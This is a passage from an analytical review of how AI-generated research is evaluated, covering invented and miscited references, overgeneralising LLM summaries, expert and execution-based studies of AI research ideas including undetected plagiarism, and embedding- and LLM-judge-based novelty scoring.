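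The evidence that language models caused much of the rise is still fairly strong. The timing fits, since papers take months to appear after submission. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed signs of model-assisted writing, and in subfields where such writing was common (a correlation of 0.44). But hurried authors may use a model for their prose and also copy references carelessly from elsewhere, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause in any single paper.

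Asking a model to recreate the reference doesn't help either. When Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models published passages that had contained invented references, the models usually invented different ones.

These audits can't be used to estimate how often models invent references, because authors remove some of the inventions before publication.

### Errors that pass a citation check

Even if every reference is real, the text may misrepresent the papers' findings. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than invented references and harder to detect. The problem is not new. The *Lancet* letter cites earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals.

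Suppose a paper reports: "In 212 men over 60 with mild hypertension, the drug lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks. We found no effect in smokers." The statements below all cite this paper, which is real and relevant.

| Statement in the review | What is wrong | What a checker has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | Covers all patients | Who took part |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 with mild hypertension. | Omits the result for smokers | The rest of the results |
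| The drug keeps blood pressure low in men over 60. | Suggests a lasting effect | Length of the trial |
| Doctors should prescribe the drug to men over 60. | Turns a finding into advice | Type of claim |

A strict checker would judge that the paper doesn't settle the first, third and fourth statements, while a lenient one might accept them because the drug, the outcome and the direction of the effect all match. The second statement is harder to check because the paper supports every word of it, and a checker that sees only the sentence about the 212 men can't detect the omission.

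Language models seem especially prone to the first kind of error. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

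The study also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. It describes the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations, based on an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries did, which is still a large difference but less than three times as many. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

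An overgeneralised claim is a grounding error even if it turns out to be true. The drug may well work in women and younger men, but this trial can't show that.

A sentence can follow its source faithfully and still be false because the source is wrong. *MedMeta* gave models abstracts with reversed findings, and the models wrote conclusions that matched them. Those conclusions would do well in a citation check. To test whether the conclusions are true, an evaluator has to look beyond the cited papers for retractions, failed replications and larger studies.

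Selective evidence is even harder to detect because the problem lies in papers that the text doesn't cite. Suppose ten sound trials have tested the drug and three found a benefit. A review that cites only those three and describes them correctly has a citation recall and precision of 1. To find the omission, the evaluator needs an independent list of the relevant trials, compiled without regard to their results. The evaluator can then see that only 30% of the trials found a benefit, compared with 100% of those cited in the review.

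A published survey can supply a list of expected references, though it has the same limits as other answer keys, and counting matches isn't enough. Leaving out seven null results matters far more than leaving out seven papers that agree with those already cited. The evaluator has to record what each missing paper found and decide whether it would change the conclusion. For a fast-moving subject, this takes a specialist, as it did in the cuprate study.

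## Novelty judged by experts

A citation check covers only the papers a text cites. To tell whether an idea is new, an evaluator also has to consider papers the text doesn't mention, and usually doesn't know which ones to look for. Many evaluators therefore ask experts how novel an idea seems.

Three related studies show how much judgments of novelty depend on what the experts do. The studies used research proposals in natural language processing (NLP), most of which came from the same language-model system or from researchers competing with it. In the first study, experts rated the proposals; in the second, they searched for earlier versions of the ideas; and in the third, researchers carried out the ideas, which took about 100 hours each.

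### Rating the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 NLP researchers to propose a new way of prompting language models. The researchers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. The study compared their proposals with those of a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which searched for papers on a topic, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

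Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written a proposal, then reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. There were three groups of 49 ideas: the human ones, the system's top-ranked ones, and ones that Si had picked by hand from the system's output.

Si and colleagues tried to make sure that the reviewers were comparing only the ideas. If the system had favoured safer topics, the scores might have reflected the topics. The human writers therefore chose from a list of seven topics, such as factuality or mathematics, and the system produced an idea for each topic they chose. Every proposal also followed the same template, with a problem, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

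Finally, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the rewritten human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues corrected only the grammar, which hides much less of the difference in style.

The proposals in the two AI groups averaged nearly 1,200 words, and the human ones about 900. Longer write-ups hardly changed the contribution scores in the *InsightPro* tests, but those scores came from LLM judges, so length could still have influenced the expert reviewers here.

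The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, system's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Several people reviewed each idea, and some reviewers are stricter than others, so the 298 reviews are not independent measurements. Si and colleagues therefore compared the scores in three ways: across all reviews, across each idea's average score, and within each reviewer's own scores for AI and human ideas. The system's top-ranked ideas scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas each time, by 0.80, 0.76 and 0.94 points respectively. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant.

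This is good evidence that the AI ideas seemed more novel on average, but weak evidence about any single idea. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, there is only about a 62% chance that a random review of an AI idea gives a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea. Reviewers also agreed poorly about which ideas were good. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether the idea belonged among the best or the worst 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a similar test at the NeurIPS conference, where reviewers judge finished papers, agreement was 66%.

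The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The system's ideas were the top picks from about 200 distinct ideas per topic. The study therefore compares a researcher's typical idea with a machine's selected one. This is realistic for someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show which could produce the better idea with the same opportunity to select.

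### Searching for the source

The reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal. Some of them checked the literature, since 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel, but nobody had told them to suspect copying.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 model-written documents and told them to presume that each was plagiarised and look for its source. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from the first study, and four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and writes them up.

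| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds step by step to that of one or two earlier papers | 9 |
| 4 | A large part of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 |
| 3 | The method resembles earlier ones, but has no exact source | 16 |
| 2 | The resemblance is very slight | 14 |
| 1 | The method is completely new | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to check them. The authors confirmed plagiarism in seven documents with a 5 (14% of the 50) and five with a 4 (10%). If the remaining cases, whose authors Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach, are all plagiarism too, the total rises from 24% to 36%. With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% is about 14% to 37%.

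One of the published examples from the first study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", got a 5. It proposes a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers. Each part of the method corresponds to a renamed part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. For example, its "resonance graph" is the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, which records how strongly each pair of items is connected. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. The reviewers in the first study had not noticed it and gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average for AI ideas.

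Plagiarism-detection tools missed these cases too. The idea generator has a check in which a language model searches for similar papers and compares them with the proposal. This check discards only about 1% of proposals, and it had passed every document that later scored a 5. Gupta and Pruthi also ran the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5 through two other tools. OpenScholar listed the true source for only one document, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, listed it for none.

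In a separate test, language models recognised 89% of disguised copies when they were also given the source paper, but only 51% to 69% when they had to find it themselves. The main difficulty is therefore finding the source, perhaps because the copies replace the terms one would search for. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports much better results with a newer checker that examines each claim separately.

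Experts who presume that a text is copied can make false accusations. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more. They may not be neutral either, since people can be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

A more serious limitation is that the experts did not search for the sources of any human-written proposals. The study therefore shows that many AI ideas were much less original than they looked, but not that they were less original than human ones. Reviewers in the first study had complained that some human ideas only applied a known technique to a new problem or added one step to an existing method. Experts following the same instructions might also have given some of these a 4.

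The label "plagiarism" also depends on whether the text credits its sources, and the template from the first study had no field for references. A human writer using it could have combined two known methods without meaning to hide them. Combining earlier methods is also common in research, so a score of 4 is ambiguous, but a 5 is much harder to excuse, at least as a claim to novelty.

An evaluator comparing the originality of AI and human proposals would have to mix them, hide their origin, and give experts the same time and instructions for both. Suppose experts traced 24% of the AI proposals and 20% of the human ones to earlier papers. The AI proposals would then be about as derivative as the human ones, although 24% sounds alarming on its own.

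### Carrying out the ideas

Because an idea can be new and still not work, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. Forty-three finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. They spent 103 hours on average and submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 blind reviews, again with scores out of 10.

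Participants could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. Reviewers also rated each project's code quality and how faithfully it followed its proposal, and the two groups scored almost the same on both. Careless work on the AI ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the results below.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
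|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The two changes differed by 1.04 points for novelty (p = 0.025) and 1.83 points for effectiveness (p = 0.003).

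After the ideas were carried out, the human ones scored higher on every criterion, but this reversal is much less certain than the larger fall in the model ideas' scores. When Si and colleagues counted each review separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but not on novelty. When they counted each idea once, none of the differences was significant (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59).

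Counting each idea once is the safer method here. Four or five people reviewed each project, and all of them saw the same experiment succeed or fail, so their verdicts are not fully independent. The same is true of panels of LLM judges with shared errors. If two reviews of the same project correlate at 0.3, the 181 reviews carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. A test that treats all 181 as independent will find significant differences too easily. The results are compatible with AI and human ideas being equally good, but also with human ideas being clearly better.

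The fall in scores is easier to measure because each idea is compared with itself. Some ideas are much better than others, which makes it hard to compare 24 ideas with 19 different ones. Subtracting an idea's first score from its second removes much of this variation.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall, because the researchers assigned the ideas at random and the executed AI ideas had started with novelty scores close to those of the whole AI pool. If the researchers had instead chosen ideas because reviewers scored them highly, some of those scores would have been lucky and would have dropped the second time.

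Reviewers of a proposal often had to assume that the method would work. Reviewers who saw results could consider the evidence, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. For example, an AI-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be no clear improvement on simply prompting the model to be empathetic.

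Ambitious experiment plans explain a little of the fall. Reviewers were excited by one AI proposal because it planned to collect ratings from native speakers of several languages. The participant running the project used ratings from a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Participants replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

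It is less obvious why the novelty scores fell. Running an experiment doesn't change which papers came before it. The field had moved on by the time of the second reviews, but that should have lowered the scores of the human ideas too. One possible reason is that a working method has to be specific, so a vague proposal with unfamiliar terms may seem original until someone writes the code and finds that the method is only a longer prompt. Another is that reviewers disappointed by the results may mark a project down on everything, including novelty. The study can't separate these explanations, so the fall in novelty scores is weaker evidence of copying than identifying the copied source would be.

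Scores before execution were mostly weakly correlated with scores afterwards, which is the most worrying result for an evaluator who has only proposals. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative. A strong correlation was never likely, because only one person carried out each idea and the scores are noisy. Even so, the ratings of these proposals poorly predicted which projects would turn out well.

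### Apparent and actual novelty

Reviewers compare a proposal with the papers they remember, so they rate apparent novelty, which depends on the reader as well as the idea. A method may seem new to someone who works on translation but familiar to someone who works on uncertainty.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how ratings change when the reader knows the relevant work. Language models generated hypotheses from the puzzles in recent preprints, and the scientists who wrote the preprints rated them. In 25,139 sets of ratings, these scientists gave lower novelty scores to hypotheses that were closer to their own. A rise of 0.1 in embedding similarity went with a novelty score about 0.3 points lower on a nine-point scale. The raters almost certainly noticed the resemblance, because they had written the paper. They were nevertheless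 more willing to pursue the hypotheses that resembled their own, so a high novelty rating doesn't mean that a scientist wants to work on an idea.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Suppose a proposal copies a little-known paper and each reviewer has a 20% chance of recognising it. Three independent reviewers will all miss it 51% of the time. If one recognises it and gives a 2 for novelty while the others give a 7, the average is 5.3, still above the average for human ideas in the first study. Averaging gives the three scores equal weight, even though the reviewer who found the source has shown that the idea is not new.

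Searching the published record can show that an idea isn't new, but it can't prove that the idea is new, because an earlier source may use different terms or the expert may stop searching too soon. A search also doesn't show how many times the same system has generated the idea. In the first study, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the system generated were distinct. A reviewer who reads one of them can't tell that the system would give much the same idea to the next person who asks.

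Carrying out the idea tests whether it is any good, regardless of whether it is new. A disguised copy of a sound method may work very well, so it could fail the second test and pass the third. An absurd method that nobody has published would do the reverse. Someone who only reads the proposal could rate either one as highly novel.

The text alone can also mislead a judge about quality. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the text preferred the untested version. Letting the judge search the literature didn't prevent this.

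The three results are therefore consistent. The AI ideas seemed newer than the human ones, but some were disguised versions of earlier work, and on average they did worse in practice than the first reviewers had expected. We can't tell how many ideas failed for each reason, because nobody applied all three tests to the same proposals.

### Studies with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Several 2026 studies repeat part of the sequence with newer models, but each lacks something that made the earlier comparison informative.

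*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the first study. Eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals from six models and 96 papers from 2026 in four areas of computer science, without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals averaged 45 for contribution and the papers 54. The gap was much wider for expected success, at 50 against 71. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on contribution (64) but lower on expected success (62). This resembles the older pattern of ideas that impress readers but would work less well in practice, although here the reviewers predicted the weakness themselves.

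Half of the AI proposals had no counterpart among the 2026 papers. These scored no higher for contribution than the others, and lower for expected success (47 against 54), which suggests that most were not good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

The human papers had an advantage in this comparison because researchers usually publish an idea after they have tried it, and many failures never become papers. The papers should therefore look more likely to succeed than new proposals from either humans or machines. The blinding worked poorly. Reviewers took 86% of the AI proposals for machine-written, but also 39% of the papers, some of which may have had help from a model. "Contribution" is broader than novelty. The six models did not include the strongest available, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

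*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports a much harsher result. One expert compared 30 generated ideas with 30 human ones already accepted as novel, preferred the human idea every time, and judged none of the generated ones novel. But the models received only a research area and a request for a novel idea, without the literature search and large-scale selection of the 2024 system. The researchers also chose 25 of the 30 pairs because an LLM judge had got them wrong, so the pairs were not a random sample.

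Other studies have no human ideas for comparison. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, had six experts rate proposals from five systems. The best two averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. Saraogi and colleagues take the ratings as evidence that multi-step systems plagiarise less, although they acknowledge running no similarity checks. This inference is hard to defend because experts can rate a copied idea highly, as the "Semantic Resonance" case showed.

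The physics proposals in the study by Liu and colleagues also can't show how experts judge the novelty of a model's ideas, because human experts supplied the goal of every project and the rubric had no criterion for novelty.

Newer models can also carry out ideas, which makes the third test much easier to run. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a test in which Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5 each produced 50 ideas and ran them. The best idea from each model beat the existing baseline. The best of 50 is a generous measure, however, and it doesn't show how the other 49 did or what researchers would have achieved with 50 attempts.

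*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models read seven NLP papers from August and September 2026 and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Other language model instances ran nearly all of these, including those the proposing model had ranked last, so the results aren't limited to the proposals the models ranked highest. Model auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new.

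"New" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet, which is easy when the original paper is only weeks old. Kanke therefore also asked model reviewers how many of ten researchers would think of the same experiment. Only 73 of the 194 experiments both went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. An experiment can therefore be unpublished and still be what most researchers would try next.

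GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. But the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for experiments proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Even among current models, those with the most original ideas don't necessarily have the ideas that seem most worth pursuing. Language models made all of these judgements and no researcher proposed competing experiments, so the study can't show whether human experts would agree or how researchers' ideas would have compared.

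## Novelty scored by software

Experts who rate a proposal may not have read the paper it resembles, so evaluators also use software, which can search millions of papers, to score novelty. They do this in two main ways. Some retrieve related papers and treat low similarity to them as novelty. Others ask an LLM judge how novel the idea is, with or without giving it papers for comparison.

### Novelty as distance

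The simplest method converts the idea and every paper in a database into embeddings, finds the paper closest to the idea, and subtracts their cosine similarity from 1. If that similarity is 0.8, the novelty score is 0.2. This approach is still common. *MindFlow* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, measures the ideas' novelty by how far they diverge in meaning from existing papers.

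The distance between a text and existing papers is easy to compute, but a large distance is not always a sign of a worthwhile new idea. A proposal to predict protein structures from railway timetables would be far from every existing paper because it makes no sense. Renaming the parts of a copied method may also increase its distance from the source, although the method is unchanged.

Embeddings may not capture which ideas people find similar. In *StructSim* (2026), people chose which of two ideas was closer to a third. Guessing would match the majority's choice 50% of the time. Across 233 cases, embeddings of the whole text matched it 51% to 52% of the time, and embeddings of key phrases 52% to 56%.

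Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, combine distance with an LLM judge. Their software retrieves related papers and computes each one's similarity to the idea. It gives the closest paper extra weight, since a single earlier paper can be enough to show that an idea isn't new:

$$s = 0.6 \times \text{highest similarity} + 0.4 \times \text{average similarity}$$

It then converts $s$ into a score from 0 to 5 and adds the judge's own novelty score, $J$:

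$$N_{\text{sim}} = \frac{5}{1 + e^{12(s - 0.72)}}, \qquad N = 0.7\,N_{\text{sim}} + 0.3\,J$$

Suppose the software retrieves five papers with similarities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. Their average is 0.67, so $s$ is 0.78 and $N_{\text{sim}}$ is 1.7. If the judge gives the idea a 4, the final score is 2.4. If the search misses the closest paper, the other four give an $s$ of 0.67 and an $N_{\text{sim}}$ of 3.2. The final score then rises to 3.5, just as it would if the idea were more novel.

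Wang and colleagues report correlations with human novelty judgements: 0.65 for the judge alone, 0.70 for similarity alone and 0.72 for the combination. They don't report how many judgements these figures are based on, and they chose the weights that gave the highest correlation, which tends to inflate the result. They also report that LLM judges agreed with experts on 71% to 79% of idea pairs, but those comparisons covered overall rating, contribution and soundness, not novelty.

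### Retrieving, re-ranking and comparing

An LLM judge can compare an idea with earlier work in more detail. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) gives an example prompt in which the judge compares a new idea with each existing one and scores it from 0, for a reworded copy, to 1, for a distinct research direction. An idea that shares about half its content with an earlier one gets 0.5.

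This only works if the list includes the right papers. The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) present in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, finds them in three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A language model turns the idea into search terms and possible paper titles. The software searches for these, and also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea.
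2. **Re-rank.** Embeddings reduce the results to 100 papers. A language model then picks the ten that best match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application.
3. **Compare.** A judge reads the idea and the ten papers, along with examples that experts have labelled, and decides whether the idea is novel.

An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new field. This definition is broad enough that a known method with a new evaluation would count as novel.

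With GPT-4o as the judge, the checker's verdicts matched the experts' on 26 of 32 test ideas, a kappa of 0.59. The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.68. Shahid and colleagues report about 13% higher agreement than with the prompt from Si and colleagues' idea generator, but that prompt matched the experts on 25 ideas, only one fewer. The experts were two of the paper's authors, and they labelled both the judge's examples and the test ideas, so the judge may have learned their particular idea of novelty.

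Another test shows how much the system depends on re-ranking. It used 58 ideas known not to be novel, 45 of them taken from published papers. The full system recognised 90% of the 58 as not novel. When the re-ranker selected papers by general relevance instead of by matching purpose, mechanism and so on, the figure fell to 14%, even though on average about eight of the ten selected papers were the same. The other two presumably often included the decisive paper. With keyword search alone, the figure was 5%. However, a checker that labelled every idea unoriginal would have scored 100%, so this test can't show how often the full system wrongly rejects a novel idea.

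### Model questions against the authors' own

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because they involve no method or experiment plan. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers published since January 2025. Language models identified the earlier work that most influenced each paper and the gaps the paper addressed, then used these to reconstruct its research question. Human checkers sampled 50 questions and confirmed that all of them matched their papers.

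Six models then read the same earlier work and wrote five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. A model won a comparison if its best question scored higher than the authors' question.

The judges scored the questions separately and then side by side. The table shows the non-obviousness results for the strongest model, GPT-5.5. In the last row, GPT-5.5 wins if both judges scored its best question higher and loses if at least one scored it lower.

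| Judge | Separately: won | Tied | Lost | Side by side: won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 48.4% | 7.1% | 79.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 49.1% | 7.6% | 53.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Both combined | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

Side-by-side judging nearly doubled GPT-5.5's combined win rate by turning ties into wins, while its losses hardly changed. The same change of format raised the losses of the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, from 44% to 52%.

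Domain experts reached the opposite verdict. For 50 cases, two experts used the judges' rubric for non-obviousness to compare the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which.

| Rater | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

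The judges' verdicts barely predicted the experts'. An expert and a judge agreed on 22% to 40% of cases, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.06. The experts didn't agree closely with each other either, giving the same verdict in 60% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.21. Expert 2 preferred the authors' question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that experts prefer the authors' questions therefore comes mostly from Expert 1.

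The best-of-five rule also inflates the judges' apparent preference for GPT-5.5. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them without ties, one of GPT-5.5's five would come first 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore no evidence that it prefers a typical GPT-5.5 question to the authors' question. But selection doesn't explain everything, because breaking ties at random would give GPT-5.5 at most five in six of them, and GPT-5.5 actually won nearly all of them.

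The rule affects the experts' result differently. They saw one GPT-5.5 question per case, apparently the one the judges scored highest, and they might have preferred one of the other four. But a developer who uses an LLM judge to pick a system's best ideas would select them the same way, and the questions selected here did poorly with the experts.

The researchers' questions also had advantages. They came from papers in the most-cited tenth of their subfields, and the software reconstructed them with knowledge of what the papers had achieved, while the models had only the earlier work. The result shows that the judges failed to recognise a difference that at least one expert saw clearly. Given these advantages, it doesn't show that researchers in general ask less obvious questions than models do.

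### Why distance pointed the wrong way

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and looked like small changes to the earlier papers. Such questions should be close to those papers, but when Sinhahajari and colleagues measured similarity with two embedding models, GPT-5.5's questions were further away than the authors' were. For questions that drew on a single earlier paper, the authors' questions had an average similarity to it of 0.61 with one embedding model and 0.54 with the other, compared with 0.59 and 0.46 for GPT-5.5's. The other five models' questions were also further away than the authors'.

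A distance-based score would therefore have rated the models' questions as more novel, possibly because narrow questions contain unusual details. For example, "Does the method still work if a tenth of the labels are wrong?" is about a single paper but includes a detail that the paper's summary may omit. A broad question about the field's central problem uses the field's standard terms, so it lies close to many papers. The reconstruction may have added to the effect, because the software wrote the authors' questions from gaps it found in the earlier work and may have repeated some of the wording.

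Asking the judges directly about narrowness worked better, up to a point. They scored how closely each question stuck to one earlier paper, dataset or metric, on a scale from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, and the least narrow of GPT-5.5's five averaged 1.17. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness strongly tracks the experts' view of novelty. In the 50 cases, Expert 1 chose the question that the judges found less narrow 72% to 76% of the time, but chance alone would give 66% to 71%, because Expert 1 and the judges both usually chose the authors' question. Expert 2's choices matched the judges' 46% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

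The researchers then removed restrictive instructions from the prompt and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions. These were much broader, but the Gemini judge's average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90. In another 50 cases, the experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%, so narrowness can't be the only thing they disliked about the model's questions.

### Similar reasons, different scores

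A judge's score and its explanation can differ in quality, even though giving an explanation may make the judge seem more trustworthy. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark, RINoBench, from 1,381 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers' novelty ratings differed by at most one point, and converted the average rating into a score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative"). For each idea, seven language models received a summary, the rubric, and the titles and abstracts of related papers (about 25 on average), then gave a score and a reason.

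The best model, GPT-5, made 86% to 90% of the arguments that reviewers had made about what was new and what was already known, but it scored novelty poorly. Its F1, averaged over the five possible scores, was 17.2 out of 100, while random scoring would give about 18. No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers considered not novel, and the models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4.

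GPT-5's scores differed from the reviewers' scores by 0.93 points on average. Given how the reviewers' scores are distributed, answering 3 every time would produce a smaller average error of 0.86.

The reasons may also be less similar than they appear. GPT-5 made many more arguments than the reviewers, and a longer list has more chances to include theirs, just as a longer summary tends to have higher ROUGE recall. Schopf and Färber had also removed papers whose reviewers relied on work outside the supplied list. Still, the results fit a judge that can list what is old and new about an idea but doesn't weigh the two as reviewers do. An idea with three familiar parts and one new part could deserve a 2 or a 4, depending on how much the new part matters.

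*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates models' written assessments of novelty instead of their scores. It pairs 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-technology conference, with what reviewers wrote about their novelty. A model reads the novelty claims from a paper's introduction and writes its own assessment. Four metrics measure how well the assessment reflects those claims, whether its balance of praise and criticism matches the reviewers', how many of the reviewers' points it covers, and how clear it is.

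In 100 comparisons between two models' assessments, the metrics matched the human raters' preference 78% of the time. The four raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72. This is good evidence that the metrics can predict which assessment people will like better, but not that the assessment is right about the paper, because the raters saw only the authors' claims and the reviewers' comments, not the earlier literature.

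The metric for "correctness" illustrates the gap. If $p_i$ and $t_i$ are the shares of positive, neutral and negative comments by the model and by the reviewers, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - t_i|$$

A model that praises the wrong contribution and criticises the wrong weakness can get a perfect 1 if the proportions match. The metric for reflecting the paper's claims rewards restating the introduction. Human reviewers tend not to do this, so they scored 2.8 out of 5 while GPT-4o scored 3.7.

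In NovBench, GPT-4o covered only 22% to 24% of the reviewers' points, compared with 86% to 90% for GPT-5 in RINoBench. The two benchmarks used different models and papers, but they also define a match differently. NovBench requires an embedding similarity of at least 0.7, while RINoBench uses another language model to decide whether two arguments correspond. The measured similarity between a judge's reasoning and that of experts therefore depends partly on the matching method.

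### Why some judges match experts and others don't

Other studies report much better agreement. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on which of two proposals was more original in about 72% of 60 judgements. The Idea Novelty Checker had a kappa of 0.59. GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas, averaged over several criteria, matched experts' scores about as well as the experts' scores matched each other.

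Stronger judges seem to help. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested model judges and distance from the closest paper on 93 ideas from Si and colleagues' first study. Scores by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, correlated at only 0.05 with the experts' novelty ratings, while GPT-5.2's correlated at 0.43. Distance scores correlated at 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the embedding model. With 93 ideas, the gap between GPT-5.2 and the best distance score could be due to chance, but the larger gap between the two judges probably isn't.

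Strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did well in the Idea Novelty Checker while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on RQ-Bench. The judge's task also matters. In the Idea Novelty Checker, the experts and the judge used the same ten papers to decide whether an idea differed from all of them, which a careful reader can settle from the texts. Whether a research question is obvious depends on what people in the field would have thought of anyway, and no list of papers contains that.

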